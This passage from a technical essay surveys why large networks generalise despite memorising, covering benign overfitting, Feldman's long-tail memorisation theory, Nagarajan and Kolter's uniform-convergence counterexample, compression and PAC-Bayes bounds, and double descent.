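| 4 | 81 | 81 | 53 | 54 |
| 8 | 89 | 87 | 60 | 51 |
| 12 | 99 | 90 | 82 | 51 |
| 14 | 100 | 83 | 92 | 51 |
| 16 | 100 | 66 | 98 | 52 |

Small tables generalise better because the training images cover a larger share of their possible patterns. With 8 inputs there are more than 200 training images per pattern on average, so a new image nearly always produces a pattern that occurred in training. With 16 inputs there are 65,536 patterns, which is more than the number of training images. The coarse papaya scale worked for the same reason.

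With 14 inputs per table, the network fits essentially every training image and still gets 83% of new ones right. With 12, it can fit 82% of shuffled labels, but when trained on true labels it gets 90% of new images right. Shuffled labels were harder to fit, and needed tables with 12 inputs to reach about the training accuracy that true labels reached with 4. They are also harder for neural networks to fit, but Chatterjee points out that this doesn't prove that neural networks do something other than memorise real data, because a system that only memorises shows the same difference.

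On this task the nearest-neighbour rule was right 97% of the time and a convolutional network 98%, so the tables were far from the best method. They compared better with the other methods on photographs. Chatterjee split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and reduced each colour channel to one bit. The tables reached 63% on test images, the same as the nearest-neighbour rule, while logistic regression reached 56% and a convolutional network 71%. Pixel-by-pixel distance between images is a much poorer guide to the class of a photograph than to that of a digit. All of these tasks have two classes and come from two datasets, so the results show that a network of tables can generalise, but not how widely.

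### Confining noise to small neighbourhoods

Belkin and colleagues looked for rules that fit every noisy label and still approach the Bayes error. One of their rules takes a weighted average of the labels of the k nearest neighbours,

score(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

and predicts 1 if the score is above 1/2. Each weight depends on distance:

wᵢ = (distance to neighbour i / distance to neighbour k + 1)^(−δ)

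The weight grows without limit as the distance shrinks to zero. At a stored input, that example's own label therefore outweighs all the others, so the training error is zero. A short distance away, the other neighbours together outweigh it.

Suppose the newcomer uses this rule for papayas with k = 11 and δ = 1/2, and only one of the eleven neighbours is mislabelled. With the distance to the twelfth neighbour as the unit of length, the weights of the other ten add up to about 13.3 on average, so the mislabelled papaya decides the answer only within a distance of about 1/13.3², or 0.006. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, it would decide the answer within a distance of about 0.3, which covers an area nearly 3,000 times as large.

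If k grows at a suitable rate with n, these regions shrink faster than the number of mislabelled examples grows, so their total probability falls to zero and the rule's error approaches the Bayes error. Belkin and colleagues prove this for δ below half the number of features, assuming η varies smoothly. They also show that the score approaches η as fast as any method can guarantee under the same assumption, including methods that don't fit the noise.

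Another of their rules uses the training examples as the corners of triangles, or of the equivalent shapes when there are more than two features. The score varies linearly between the corners. If one corner of a triangle has the wrong label, the rule is wrong only where that corner contributes more than half of the score, which is a quarter of the triangle. With d features the fraction is 1/2ᵈ, or about one in a thousand for ten features. The nearest-neighbour rule would be wrong on about a tenth of the same ten-feature shape. The second rule's error stays above the Bayes error however much data there is, but the gap shrinks as the number of features grows.

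Belkin and colleagues prove that if a classifier fits all its examples and approaches the Bayes error, and every input has some chance of an atypical label, then with enough data there is a misclassified point arbitrarily close to every input. A random test input will hardly ever land on such a point, so the population error, which is an average over random inputs, can still be low. But someone who searches for such a point can find one. Belkin and colleagues suggest that this may explain adversarial examples, which are inputs that have been deliberately changed by a tiny amount so that a neural network misclassifies them.

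### Hiding noise in many weak features

Most modern methods fit weights instead of averaging neighbours. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, studied the simplest such method. Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of features and measures error by the squared difference. With more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly. The standard choice is the set with the smallest length,

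θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

where each row of X holds the features of one example and y lists the outcomes.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. One feature, with variance 1, determines the outcome apart from noise. Another million features are irrelevant, each with variance 0.00001. Each example has its own pattern of irrelevant features, and any two patterns are almost uncorrelated. The fitted weights include a small multiple of each training example's pattern, which fits the noise in that example's outcome. A new example has a different pattern, so these corrections hardly affect its prediction, which depends mostly on the relevant feature.

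S is the total variance of the irrelevant features, which is 10 here, and p is their number. The weight on the relevant feature is about n/(n + S), or 99%, of its correct value. Noise adds about 1/n + n/p, or only 0.002, times its variance to the prediction error.

Changing these numbers can ruin the result. With a variance of 0.1 for each irrelevant feature, S is 100,000 and the weight on the relevant feature falls to 1% of its correct value. The fingerprints then absorb the signal as well as the noise. Predictions for new examples are close to zero whatever the value of the relevant feature, so the method has become a memorisation machine with zero as its default. With only 2,000 irrelevant features, the patterns overlap too much, and the noise increases the prediction error by about its own variance.

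Bartlett and colleagues give conditions that cover any set of variances. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data along independent directions, scaled so that λ₁ = 1. They define two measures of how many directions remain after the first k:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

If the remaining variances are all equal, both measures simply count them. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. This separates a few strong directions from many weak ones. The excess error from noise is then, up to constant factors, the noise variance times

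k*/n + n/R_{k*}

Overfitting is benign if three ratios shrink to zero as n grows:

- r₀/n, which means that the total variance is small compared with the number of examples, so the fit does not lose the signal
- k*/n, which means that there are few strong directions compared with examples
- n/R_{k*}, which means that there are far more weak directions than examples, with variances that are not too unequal.

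In the example with a million irrelevant features, r₀ is 11, k* is 1 and R₁ is 1,000,000, so the three ratios are 0.011, 0.001 and 0.001.

The first and third conditions are hard to satisfy together, because the weak directions must be numerous but have little total variance. For a fixed distribution with infinitely many features, few patterns of variance qualify. Among variances of the form 1/(k^α · ln^β(k + 1)), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 do. Many more patterns work if the number of features is finite but grows faster than n.

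Bartlett and colleagues caution that their theorem does not apply directly to neural networks. Even very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training, do not satisfy its assumption that the data have independent components. How length is measured when choosing the shortest weights also matters. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that with other measures, such as the sum of their absolute values, whether overfitting is benign can depend on whether the data follow a bell curve.

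### Rare subgroups

In these cases, fitting the noise neither harms nor helps prediction. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, observes that other methods predict at least as well on the same problems without fitting every training example, so benign interpolation cannot explain why the best image classifiers fit every one. Feldman argues that accurate prediction on real data often requires memorising individual examples.

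A class such as "bird" contains a few common subgroups and a great many rare ones, for example different species photographed from different angles. Some subgroups therefore appear only once in a sample of n images. If the right label for such an image can't be inferred from the rest of the sample, a learner can get it right only by memorising it.

The benefit of memorising a subgroup's only training example depends on how common the subgroup is. If the subgroup makes up about 1/n of the population, memorising the example improves accuracy on future images by an amount of order 1/n, but if it is far rarer, memorising gains almost nothing. With only one image from each subgroup, the learner cannot distinguish the more common subgroups from the far rarer ones, so it has to memorise all of these images to avoid losing accuracy on the more common subgroups.

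Feldman's theorem puts a price on not doing so. In its simplest form, each subgroup is a single input with a fixed, correct label. Then

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of single examples that the classifier gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a subgroup that appears exactly once in the sample. Feldman considers 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, where the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroups, and τ is 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on these examples gets 90% of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. The lowest achievable error is about 15%.

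If the labels of different subgroups are unrelated, a memorisation machine achieves that 15% error rate, because about 17% of new inputs come from unseen subgroups, on which any learner is wrong 90% of the time. The machine does well here only because each subgroup is a single input that can come up again. When each subgroup contains many different images, Feldman must also assume that a classifier's answer for one image tends to carry over to the rest of its subgroup. Nearest-neighbour rules usually satisfy this assumption, but a memorisation machine doesn't.

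The argument supports memorising only some labels. If a mislabelled image comes from a subgroup with many other examples, a learner can infer the right label from those, and memorising the wrong one can do harm. When an image is the only one from its subgroup, its label is the best available evidence even though it may be wrong, and a learner that ignores such labels will lose accuracy on average.

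Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image collections including ImageNet and CIFAR-100. They scored each training image by how much a network's accuracy on that image depended on having trained on it. Some of the memorised images were mislabelled or outliers, but others were correctly labelled and unusual. Removing memorised images from the training set lowered test accuracy significantly. They also found many pairs of similar-looking images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training image made the network much less accurate on the paired test image but hardly affected its accuracy on other test images.

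Indirect evidence comes from differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can influence the classifier. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* cites a private method that reaches 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. The same models trained without privacy reach 99.2% and 92.8%. The theory predicts such a loss, though privacy could also lower accuracy in other ways.

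Arpit and colleagues' experiments seem to contradict the theory, since dropout made random labels harder to fit but had little effect on accuracy on real data. Feldman replies that nearly all of the regularised networks in those experiments still fitted the true labels almost perfectly, although their test accuracy was at most 78%. They were therefore still memorising many true labels. Two forms of regularisation lowered training accuracy slightly, to about 97%. With those two, networks that were worse at fitting random labels also had lower test accuracy.

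Later reviews accept the argument with limits. *SoK* (2023) points out that not every memorised example helps on a test example, and that a learner cannot tell a useful rare example from a mislabelled one during training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) mentions supporting evidence from language tasks but warns that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, propose that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features.

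### How prior knowledge decides whether memorising helps

Feldman's argument requires that the labels are mostly right and that the learner has no better way to predict them. In *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, Cheng and Barber (2026) make both conditions precise for linear regression with at least as many features as examples.

In the simplest case, someone measures many unrelated quantities once each, with noise of variance σ². The true values follow a bell curve around zero with variance v. The best estimate of each value is the measurement multiplied by v/(v + σ²), which pulls it towards zero. The training error is the average squared difference between the estimates and the measurements, and it works out as

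training error of the best estimate = σ⁴ / (v + σ²)

An estimate that removed all the noise would have a training error of σ². With v = 1, the best estimate's training error is 1% of σ² when σ² is 0.01, 50% when σ² is 1, and 99% when σ² is 100. The best estimate nearly reproduces precise measurements, including their noise, but gives very noisy ones almost no weight.

For other distributions of true values, Cheng and Barber use V, the variance of the true values, and J, the Fisher information, which is large when the distribution has sharp peaks. V is never smaller than 1/J, and the two are equal only for a bell curve. They prove that if σ² is at most 1/J, any estimate with a training error above Jσ⁴ predicts worse than the best one. Memorising is then necessary, meaning that the training error must be well below σ², though not zero. If σ² is at least V, any estimate with a training error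 below σ² − V predicts worse than the best one, so overfitting is harmful.

J depends on prior knowledge. Someone who knows that most of the true values are close to zero has a sharply peaked distribution, so 1/J is small and memorising is necessary only if there is almost no noise. Someone with little idea what to expect has to rely on individual measurements, much as Feldman's learner has to rely on a single image from a rare subgroup. For noise levels between 1/J and V, the best training error relative to the noise can rise and fall as the noise increases, and Cheng and Barber leave open what determines it.

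### Learning a rule and its exceptions

Memorising can also be part of the task. A language model should learn that English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but it also has to remember "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study data in which a linear rule determines most labels and coin flips determine the remaining fraction ε, called facts. The learner doesn't know which labels are facts. They measure how often it gets the rule wrong on new inputs and how often it gets the stored facts wrong.

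A linear classifier cannot do well on both the rule and the facts. If it learned the rule perfectly, it would get half of the facts wrong, because their labels are set by coin flips and match the rule only half the time.

Kernel methods can do both. They predict from the similarity between a new input and every training input. In this model, only two properties of the similarity function matter. One is the strength of its linear part, μ₁, which the method uses to learn the rule. The other, μ⋆, measures how much more similar an input is to itself than the linear part implies, and the method uses this extra similarity to store facts. For regression with squared error, the best balance is

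μ⋆² / μ₁² = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

This balance is 0.94 when a tenth of the labels are facts and 1.45 when a fifth are. At this balance, the method recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any kernel of this kind can with squared error. With a smaller μ⋆, it needs a penalty on large weights to learn the rule equally well, and the penalty makes it forget some facts. With a larger μ⋆, it recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

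In one case, with ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 examples per feature, the kernel method's lowest error on the rule is 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. The difference matters more with a lot of data, because the kernel method's error falls as 1/√n, while the best possible error falls as 1/n. The kernel method's rate is the same with a penalty that prevents memorisation, so memorising does not explain the slower improvement.

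Farné and colleagues then tested convolutional networks on 6,144 CIFAR-10 photographs. They labelled cats +1 and dogs −1, and gave 1,228 cars random labels. They trained each network, froze everything except its last layer, and refitted that layer with different penalties. A two-layer network with random, untrained features got many of the car labels wrong at the penalty that gave the best accuracy on new cats and dogs. Training the features reduced this conflict between memorising the cars and classifying new cats and dogs. A trained four-layer network reproduced every car label at the penalty that was best for cats and dogs.

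The experiment used one dataset and a few architectures, and Farné and colleagues do not claim that depth alone caused the difference. The test images included no cars, so remembering the car labels could not have improved test accuracy. The result shows that memorising need not interfere with a rule, which is a weaker claim than Feldman's.

### Memorising networks that fail

Some neural networks that fit every example are no better than a memorisation machine. In *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024) consider noise-free problems with two classes separated by at least some minimum distance. For almost any such problem and any sample of N examples, they construct a network that fits the whole sample but is right on at most 51% of new inputs. It needs only about √N weights, close to the fewest that can fit N arbitrary labels. They build it by compressing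 each input to a single number and then giving as many unseen inputs as possible the wrong label.

A network's width can also limit how well it predicts. For any fixed number of units per layer, Yu and colleagues describe a problem with more features than that number. Every network of that width that fits the sample is at most 51% accurate on this problem, however large the sample is.

They also give a practical method for building a network that fits the sample and generalises. It groups training examples with the same label into regions and gives every input in a region that label, so its answers to new inputs depend on nearby examples, as in the nearest-neighbour rule. To find how much data this takes, draw a ball around each possible input with a radius just under a third of the distance to the other class. Let B be the smallest number of these balls that covers all the inputs. The network's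 error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

N ≥ B · ln(B/δ) / ε

For 100 balls, an error of 10% and 95% confidence, about 7,600 examples are enough. But B can grow exponentially with the number of features, and for some problems every method that fits all the examples needs exponentially many of them. The networks are also large, since their number of weights grows like N² times the number of features. On CIFAR-10 they were less accurate than networks trained with SGD.

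Very small networks can generalise too. For each of these problems, some fixed number of weights is enough to fit a sample of any size. Yu and colleagues prove that every network of that size that fits the sample predicts well once N is somewhat larger than the square of its number of weights. The network that predicts badly has about √N weights, so it grows with the sample and always has enough weights to fit arbitrary labels. However, if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no efficient algorithm can always find the small network.

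## Does capacity explain why large networks generalise?

The classical explanation for good prediction is that the learning rule chose its classifier from a class of small capacity. Large networks can fit random labels, so the class of all classifiers they can represent is far too large for this explanation. But training may reach only a small part of that class. If the capacity of this part, called the network's effective capacity, were small, the classical explanation would still work.

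Sterkenburg and colleagues set out why the random-label experiments count against this:

1. If effective capacity were small, the generalisation gap would be small whatever the labels were.
2. With random labels on CIFAR-10, every classifier has a population error of 90%.
3. The training error would therefore also have to be close to 90%.
4. It was zero, so effective capacity is large.

The same network, trained by the same method on true labels, predicted well, so a small effective class cannot explain its good predictions.

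### Label noise puts a floor under the gap

A second argument, which doesn't need random labels, is that any classifier with zero training error has a gap at least as large as the Bayes error, q, however large the sample. On the island where one papaya in ten tastes the opposite of what its position predicts, q is 0.10, so the gap stays at 0.10 or more. Uniform convergence would require the gap to fall below any margin the newcomer chose, given enough papayas.

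Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that bounds on the gap are vacuous for such classifiers. That seems too strong when q is small. The nearest-neighbour rule has an error of 0.18 on this island, so a bound of 0.20 on its gap would be correct and much better than chance. Noisier labels leave less room for a useful bound, which has to lie between 0.40 and 0.50 if 40% of the labels are wrong.

The argument is also weak for clean benchmarks. The best CIFAR-10 model that Recht and colleagues tested misclassified 1.6% of the original test images, so the Bayes error is probably at most about 1.6%. Noise this small cannot explain why the standard bounds for such networks are above 1.

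### Uniform convergence over the classifiers that training reaches

The effective-capacity argument counts every classifier that training could reach on any labels. With true labels, training may reach only a much smaller set, and a bound that covered only this set might be small. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed a case in which even this narrower bound is too large to explain generalisation.

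They shrink the class as far as possible by fixing the distribution, setting aside a fraction δ of all possible samples as misleading, and keeping only the classifiers that training returns on the remaining samples. The tightest uniform bound is then the largest difference between training error and population error for any of these classifiers on any of the remaining samples.

In their simplest example, each input has two parts. The signal part consists of a few features that point one way for the label +1 and the opposite way for −1. The noise part consists of D features that follow a bell curve with variance 32/D and have nothing to do with the label. Training is a single pass that adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label, and uses the total as the weights. The classifier predicts the sign of the weighted sum.

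With 1,000 examples and a million noise features, the contributions to the score, multiplied by the true label so that a positive total is a correct answer, are roughly:

| Input | Signal | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The weights contain a copy of each training example's noise. As with the million irrelevant features in linear regression, these copies hardly affect how the classifier labels a new example, so it is wrong on only about 0.004% of new inputs. But if someone reverses the noise in every training example and keeps the labels, the classifier misclassifies every altered example.

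The bell curve is symmetric, so the reversed sample is as likely as the original. If δ is 0.1, the bound can exclude up to 10% of samples, which leaves at least 80% that remain along with their reversed partners. For nearly all of these, the classifier trained on the original has a population error close to 0 but an error of 1 on the partner. The tightest uniform bound is therefore close to 1, even though every classifier it covers may predict almost perfectly.

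A neural network behaved the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the number of training examples rose from about 4,000 to 65,000. They then moved every training point onto the other sphere and changed its label to match. The new points had the same distribution as the originals, but the network misclassified all of them. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that training finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but irregular close to the training points.

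The construction relies on an important technicality. It uses samples on which an accurate classifier has a high error, whereas a guarantee only has to exclude samples on which an inaccurate classifier has a low error. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that no such result is possible for one-sided bounds, which limit only how far the population error can exceed the training error. If every classifier in the set has a population error below ε, the population error cannot exceed the training error by more than ε. But using that fact requires already knowing that the classifiers predict well, which the bound was meant to prove. Nagarajan and Kolter add that existing techniques bound both directions, and that their result does not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

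They also found a more practical problem with the many bounds that depend on the size of the trained weights, or on how far training moved them. When they trained a five-layer network on MNIST one example at a time, these quantities grew with the size of the training set. Ten times as much data reduced the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but increased two published bounds by a factor of nearly 5. The problem was less severe when the network trained on larger batches.

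### What a worst-case theorem leaves open

None of this contradicts the classical theorems. They concern guarantees that cover every distribution, and a rule can succeed on a particular distribution without such a guarantee, as the nearest-neighbour rule does on the unit interval. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the theorems' conclusions follow if the class is simple, which it isn't here.

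If this reply is right, the theorems still hold, but something other than small capacity must explain why large networks predict well. In the abstract of his lecture *Modern machine learning methods*, Peter Bartlett writes that the success of these methods seems to come from different mechanisms from those of classical theory, and he lists implicit bias and benign overfitting as topics. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others, although nobody designed it to do so.

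### Bounds from compression

Another family of bounds depends on the classifier that training returns, and much less on the size of the class. The simplest of them changes one step in the union bound. For M classifiers, the earlier derivation gave each one an equal share of the failure probability δ. The shares need not be equal. Before the data arrive, give each classifier h a weight P(h), with weights that add up to at most 1, and let its share be δ · P(h). Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h at once,

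population error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Equal weights of 1/M give the usual bound for M classifiers. With unequal weights, the class can be countably infinite. The weights are called a prior, although they don't have to reflect anyone's beliefs about how likely each classifier is to be right.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends weights based on file size. If a fixed file format describes a classifier in C bits, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a training error of zero and 95% confidence, this gives:

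| Size of the description | Limit on population error |
|---|---|
| 4,000 bits | 0.17 |
| 50,000 bits | 0.59 |
| 166,000 bits | 1.07 |
| 52.8 million bits | 19 |

The last row is a network with 1.65 million weights, the size of the small Inception, stored uncompressed at 32 bits per weight. The third row is the minimum space needed to store 50,000 random labels from ten classes. A network that has memorised such labels cannot be compressed much below that size, because its file also encodes the labels. The limit there is above 1, which is consistent with such a network being wrong on 90% of new examples.

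With true labels, the same architecture may compress much further. The bound can therefore differ between the two cases, unlike any bound based only on the architecture and the images. Wilson makes this the main argument for the approach.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, reduce the complexity term further by covering a whole distribution Q of classifiers. The term ln(1/P(h)) becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how far Q is from the prior P. If P is uniform over M classifiers and Q is uniform over k of them, the divergence is ln(M/k) instead of ln M. When many settings of the weights work equally well, the bound therefore leaves out the information needed to single out one of them. In the version that *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses, the complexity term depends on the total prior probability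 of all the functions that fit the sample.

Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and co-authors, who proved with at least 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. The simple formula above gives the same limit for a file of about 500 bytes. This limit is well below the 90% error rate of random guessing, but about ten times the error rate of the best CIFAR-10 model that Recht and colleagues tested.

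Researchers have since extended the method to language models. *Requential Coding* (2026) compares models of different sizes trained on the same 2 billion tokens, or pieces of text, and reports that both the limits and the actual test loss fall as the models grow. Earlier work compressed each model by rounding its weights, which gave competitive limits only for small models trained for a long time. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses only the change that further training makes to an already trained model, since anyone with the original can rebuild the new model from that change. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a related limit to models that grade other models' answers.

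These results show that useful guarantees for large networks are possible, but they explain less about why the networks predict well. Nagarajan and Kolter noted in 2019 that the strongest bounds held only for a compressed, randomised or otherwise modified version of the trained network. In their linear example, deleting the noise weights gives a classifier with a good bound, but they prove that no uniform bound for the original classifier can be derived from this bound, and that PAC-Bayes bounds for the original are nearly useless too. A bound based on a network's small compressed size also does not explain why training on photographs should produce a network that compresses so well.

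### No measure works everywhere

A bound can be valid and still be a poor guide to which of two networks will predict better. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared over 40 complexity measures with how well the networks generalised. Some measures looked promising and others failed badly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined the worst cases instead of the averages. Each of the 24 measures it tested had at least one set-up in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation.

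*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that some failure of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose d inputs that the class shatters are labelled by coin flips, and two learning rules receive a sample of d/2 examples. One rule ignores the sample and always returns the same labelling, which happens to be the true one, so its population error is 0. The other fits the sample and labels the remaining inputs with new coin flips, so its population error is at least about 1/4.

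Someone who sees only the sample and the resulting classifier cannot tell which of the two rules produced the classifier, because in both cases it fits the sample and its other labels look like coin flips. When the sample is no larger than half the VC dimension, any estimate of the population error computed from the sample, the classifier and the model class must therefore be off by at least about 1/8 in one of the two cases.

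Knowing the learning rule is not always enough to estimate a classifier's error from its training sample. A rule that learns well from few examples must favour some labellings over others, and it predicts well if the true labelling is one of those it favours. But a true labelling that it doesn't favour can produce the same sample, and the rule then returns the same classifier, which is now wrong. In one example from Gastpar and colleagues, there are 11 labels and any two classifiers in the class agree on only 1/11 of inputs, so the error is either 0 or about 0.91. For the rules they consider, no method can estimate the error to within 0.45 with a probability of more than about 0.6 on every problem, compared with 0.5 for choosing between 0 and 0.91 by coin flip.

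The theorems concern bounds that are tight for every distribution. They don't rule out a bound that is tight for photographs, and they don't apply to held-out data, which provide information that the training sample lacks. Gastpar and colleagues accept that people can disagree about how much this matters in practice. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for very large models state which distributions or learning rules it is meant for.

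### Preferences instead of restrictions

Wilson argues that none of this calls for a new theory. In Wilson's view, a learner can avoid overfitting by keeping every classifier in its class and preferring some to others, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. The mistake is to think that it can do so only by excluding classifiers.

The example is a polynomial of high degree, fitted by minimising

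error on the training data + Σ γʲ wⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a given coefficient costs 1,024 times as much on x¹⁰ as it does on the constant term. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is close to a straight line, because the higher terms would add cost without improving the fit. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses its higher terms and can still fit them. Wilson shows a polynomial of degree 150 doing both. In a separate comparison on three problems, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, at every sample size.

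So a model that isn't a neural network can fit random labels and also predict well on real ones, with a preference that someone has written down. For neural networks, the preference has to come from somewhere else. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a setting with low training loss, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. If that holds widely, SGD is not the main source of the preference. Wilson suggests that simple solutions take up much more of the space of possible weights than solutions that overfit, and that their share grows with the size of the network. Wilson says it is still an open question why larger networks should be more compressible after training.

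### Double descent

Classical theory suggests that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. It falls while the model is too simple to capture the pattern, then rises as the model begins to fit noise. In 2019 Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal described several methods for which test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again as the model grows further. This pattern is called double descent, and Wilson traces it back at least to work by Opper and others in 1989.

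Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are n = 1,000 examples and p independent features that follow the same bell curve. Up to the threshold, take the weights with the smallest squared error, and beyond it take the shortest weights that fit exactly. The noise in the training outcomes then adds to the prediction error, on average, its own variance multiplied by

p / (n − p − 1) if p is below n − 1, and n / (p − n − 1) if p is above n + 1

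| Features | Noise variance multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 9.1 |
| 990 | 110 |
| 1,010 | 111 |
| 1,100 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |

With 1,000 features, only one set of weights fits all 1,000 outcomes, and those weights are usually very large. With more features, many sets of weights fit exactly, and the shortest weight vector that does so gets shorter as features are added. The table covers only the noise. The full curve also depends on how much of the pattern the features capture and how much of it the shortest weight vector loses.

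In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that for methods other than deep networks, the second descent comes from switching to a different way of adding parameters. They reran the 2019 experiments, including one on decision trees with 10,000 images from MNIST. A tree divides the inputs into regions called leaves and gives each leaf one prediction. The original experiment first increased the number of leaves in a single tree. A tree cannot have more leaves than examples, so the experiment then added parameters by averaging more and more full-sized trees.

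A model built from decision trees can be made larger by adding leaves to each tree or by adding more trees. When Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and held the number of trees fixed, the test error fell and then either rose or levelled off. When they added trees, it only fell. The second descent began exactly where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and by switching earlier they could move the peak or remove it. The same was true of boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

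The switch is harder to see in linear regression. Curth and colleagues prove that once there are more features than examples, the exact fit with the shortest weight vector is the same as an ordinary fit with only as many features as examples, each a combination of the original ones. Adding more original features improves these combinations without increasing the number of weights to be fitted. By separating the two steps, Curth and colleagues could produce a curve with several peaks, none of which had to be at the interpolation threshold.

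They then replaced the number of parameters with a measure of how the model uses its training labels. Each of these methods predicts a weighted sum of those labels, with weights s₁(x), …, sₙ(x) that depend on the input. The effective number of parameters is

n × (average over inputs of s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)²)

An average of the k nearest neighbours gives each of the k labels weight 1/k, so with n training examples its effective number of parameters is n/k. An interpolating model puts all its weight on the stored label at each training input, so its effective number there is n, but on new inputs it can be much smaller. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number on new inputs, the second descent folded back and the curves were U-shaped again.

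The distinction between old and new inputs also helps explain why statisticians rarely saw a second descent. They often measured error by drawing new outcomes at the training inputs. At those inputs, every interpolating model predicts the outcome it was trained on, so its expected squared error is twice the noise variance, whatever the model's size.

This restores the classical curve, but it does not restore the classical guarantee, because the effective number of parameters depends on the trained model and the new inputs and so does not limit the error in advance. A low effective number also does not mean that a model predicts well. A memorisation machine that gives a fixed default answer to new inputs uses n effective parameters on its stored inputs and none on new ones, because its answer to a new input does not depend on the training labels.

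Curth and colleagues leave the question open for deep networks. For those, Wilson uses a different count, the number of directions in which changing the weights would noticeably raise the training loss. In Wilson's experiments with an image network and a linear model, this number rose up to the interpolation threshold and then fell along with the test error. Curth and colleagues object that even in linear regression, such a count does not fall once there are more features than examples, so it cannot explain double descent there.

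### Simple classes and simple classifiers

Many of these explanations have three steps: a network can represent a huge range of classifiers, training picks a simple one among those that fit, and simple classifiers predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training favours some classifiers over others, but they object to the claim that simple classifiers predict well.

The classical theorems link generalisation to the simplicity of a class of classifiers. The individual classifiers need not be simple, as the scrambled rectangles showed. The newer explanations instead rely on properties of a single classifier, such as small weights, smoothness or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links any such property to good prediction. They doubt that there will be one, because a description that is short in one language can be long in another. In their view,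 calling such a property "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor.

The compression bound is the obvious counterexample, since it does apply to a single classifier. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bound depends on the prior. One file format might describe rectangles briefly, while another describes rectangles at great length and some erratic pattern in a few bits. The bound is equally valid for both. On the simple island, only the first format gives the newcomer a small bound, because the tasty papayas do fill a square.

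The reply is right about explanation, but the bound is still useful as evidence. Once the newcomer has fixed a format, a short file that fits many papayas is good evidence about new ones, assuming only that the island's papayas are independent draws. Explaining why such a file exists requires a further assumption. For photographs, Lotfi and co-authors appeal to the large amount of structure in real datasets, but Sterkenburg and colleagues think this is the kind of assumption that needs defending.

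They consider three ways to defend it. The first is to claim that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as such a general claim. The second is to point to how people collect and organise data, which may build simple patterns into datasets. The third is to study one field at a time. Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that natural images have particular statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. Work by Teney and co-authors supports this third approach, finding that the biases of standard networks suit image classification but not tabular data.

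### A bound that shows the assumption

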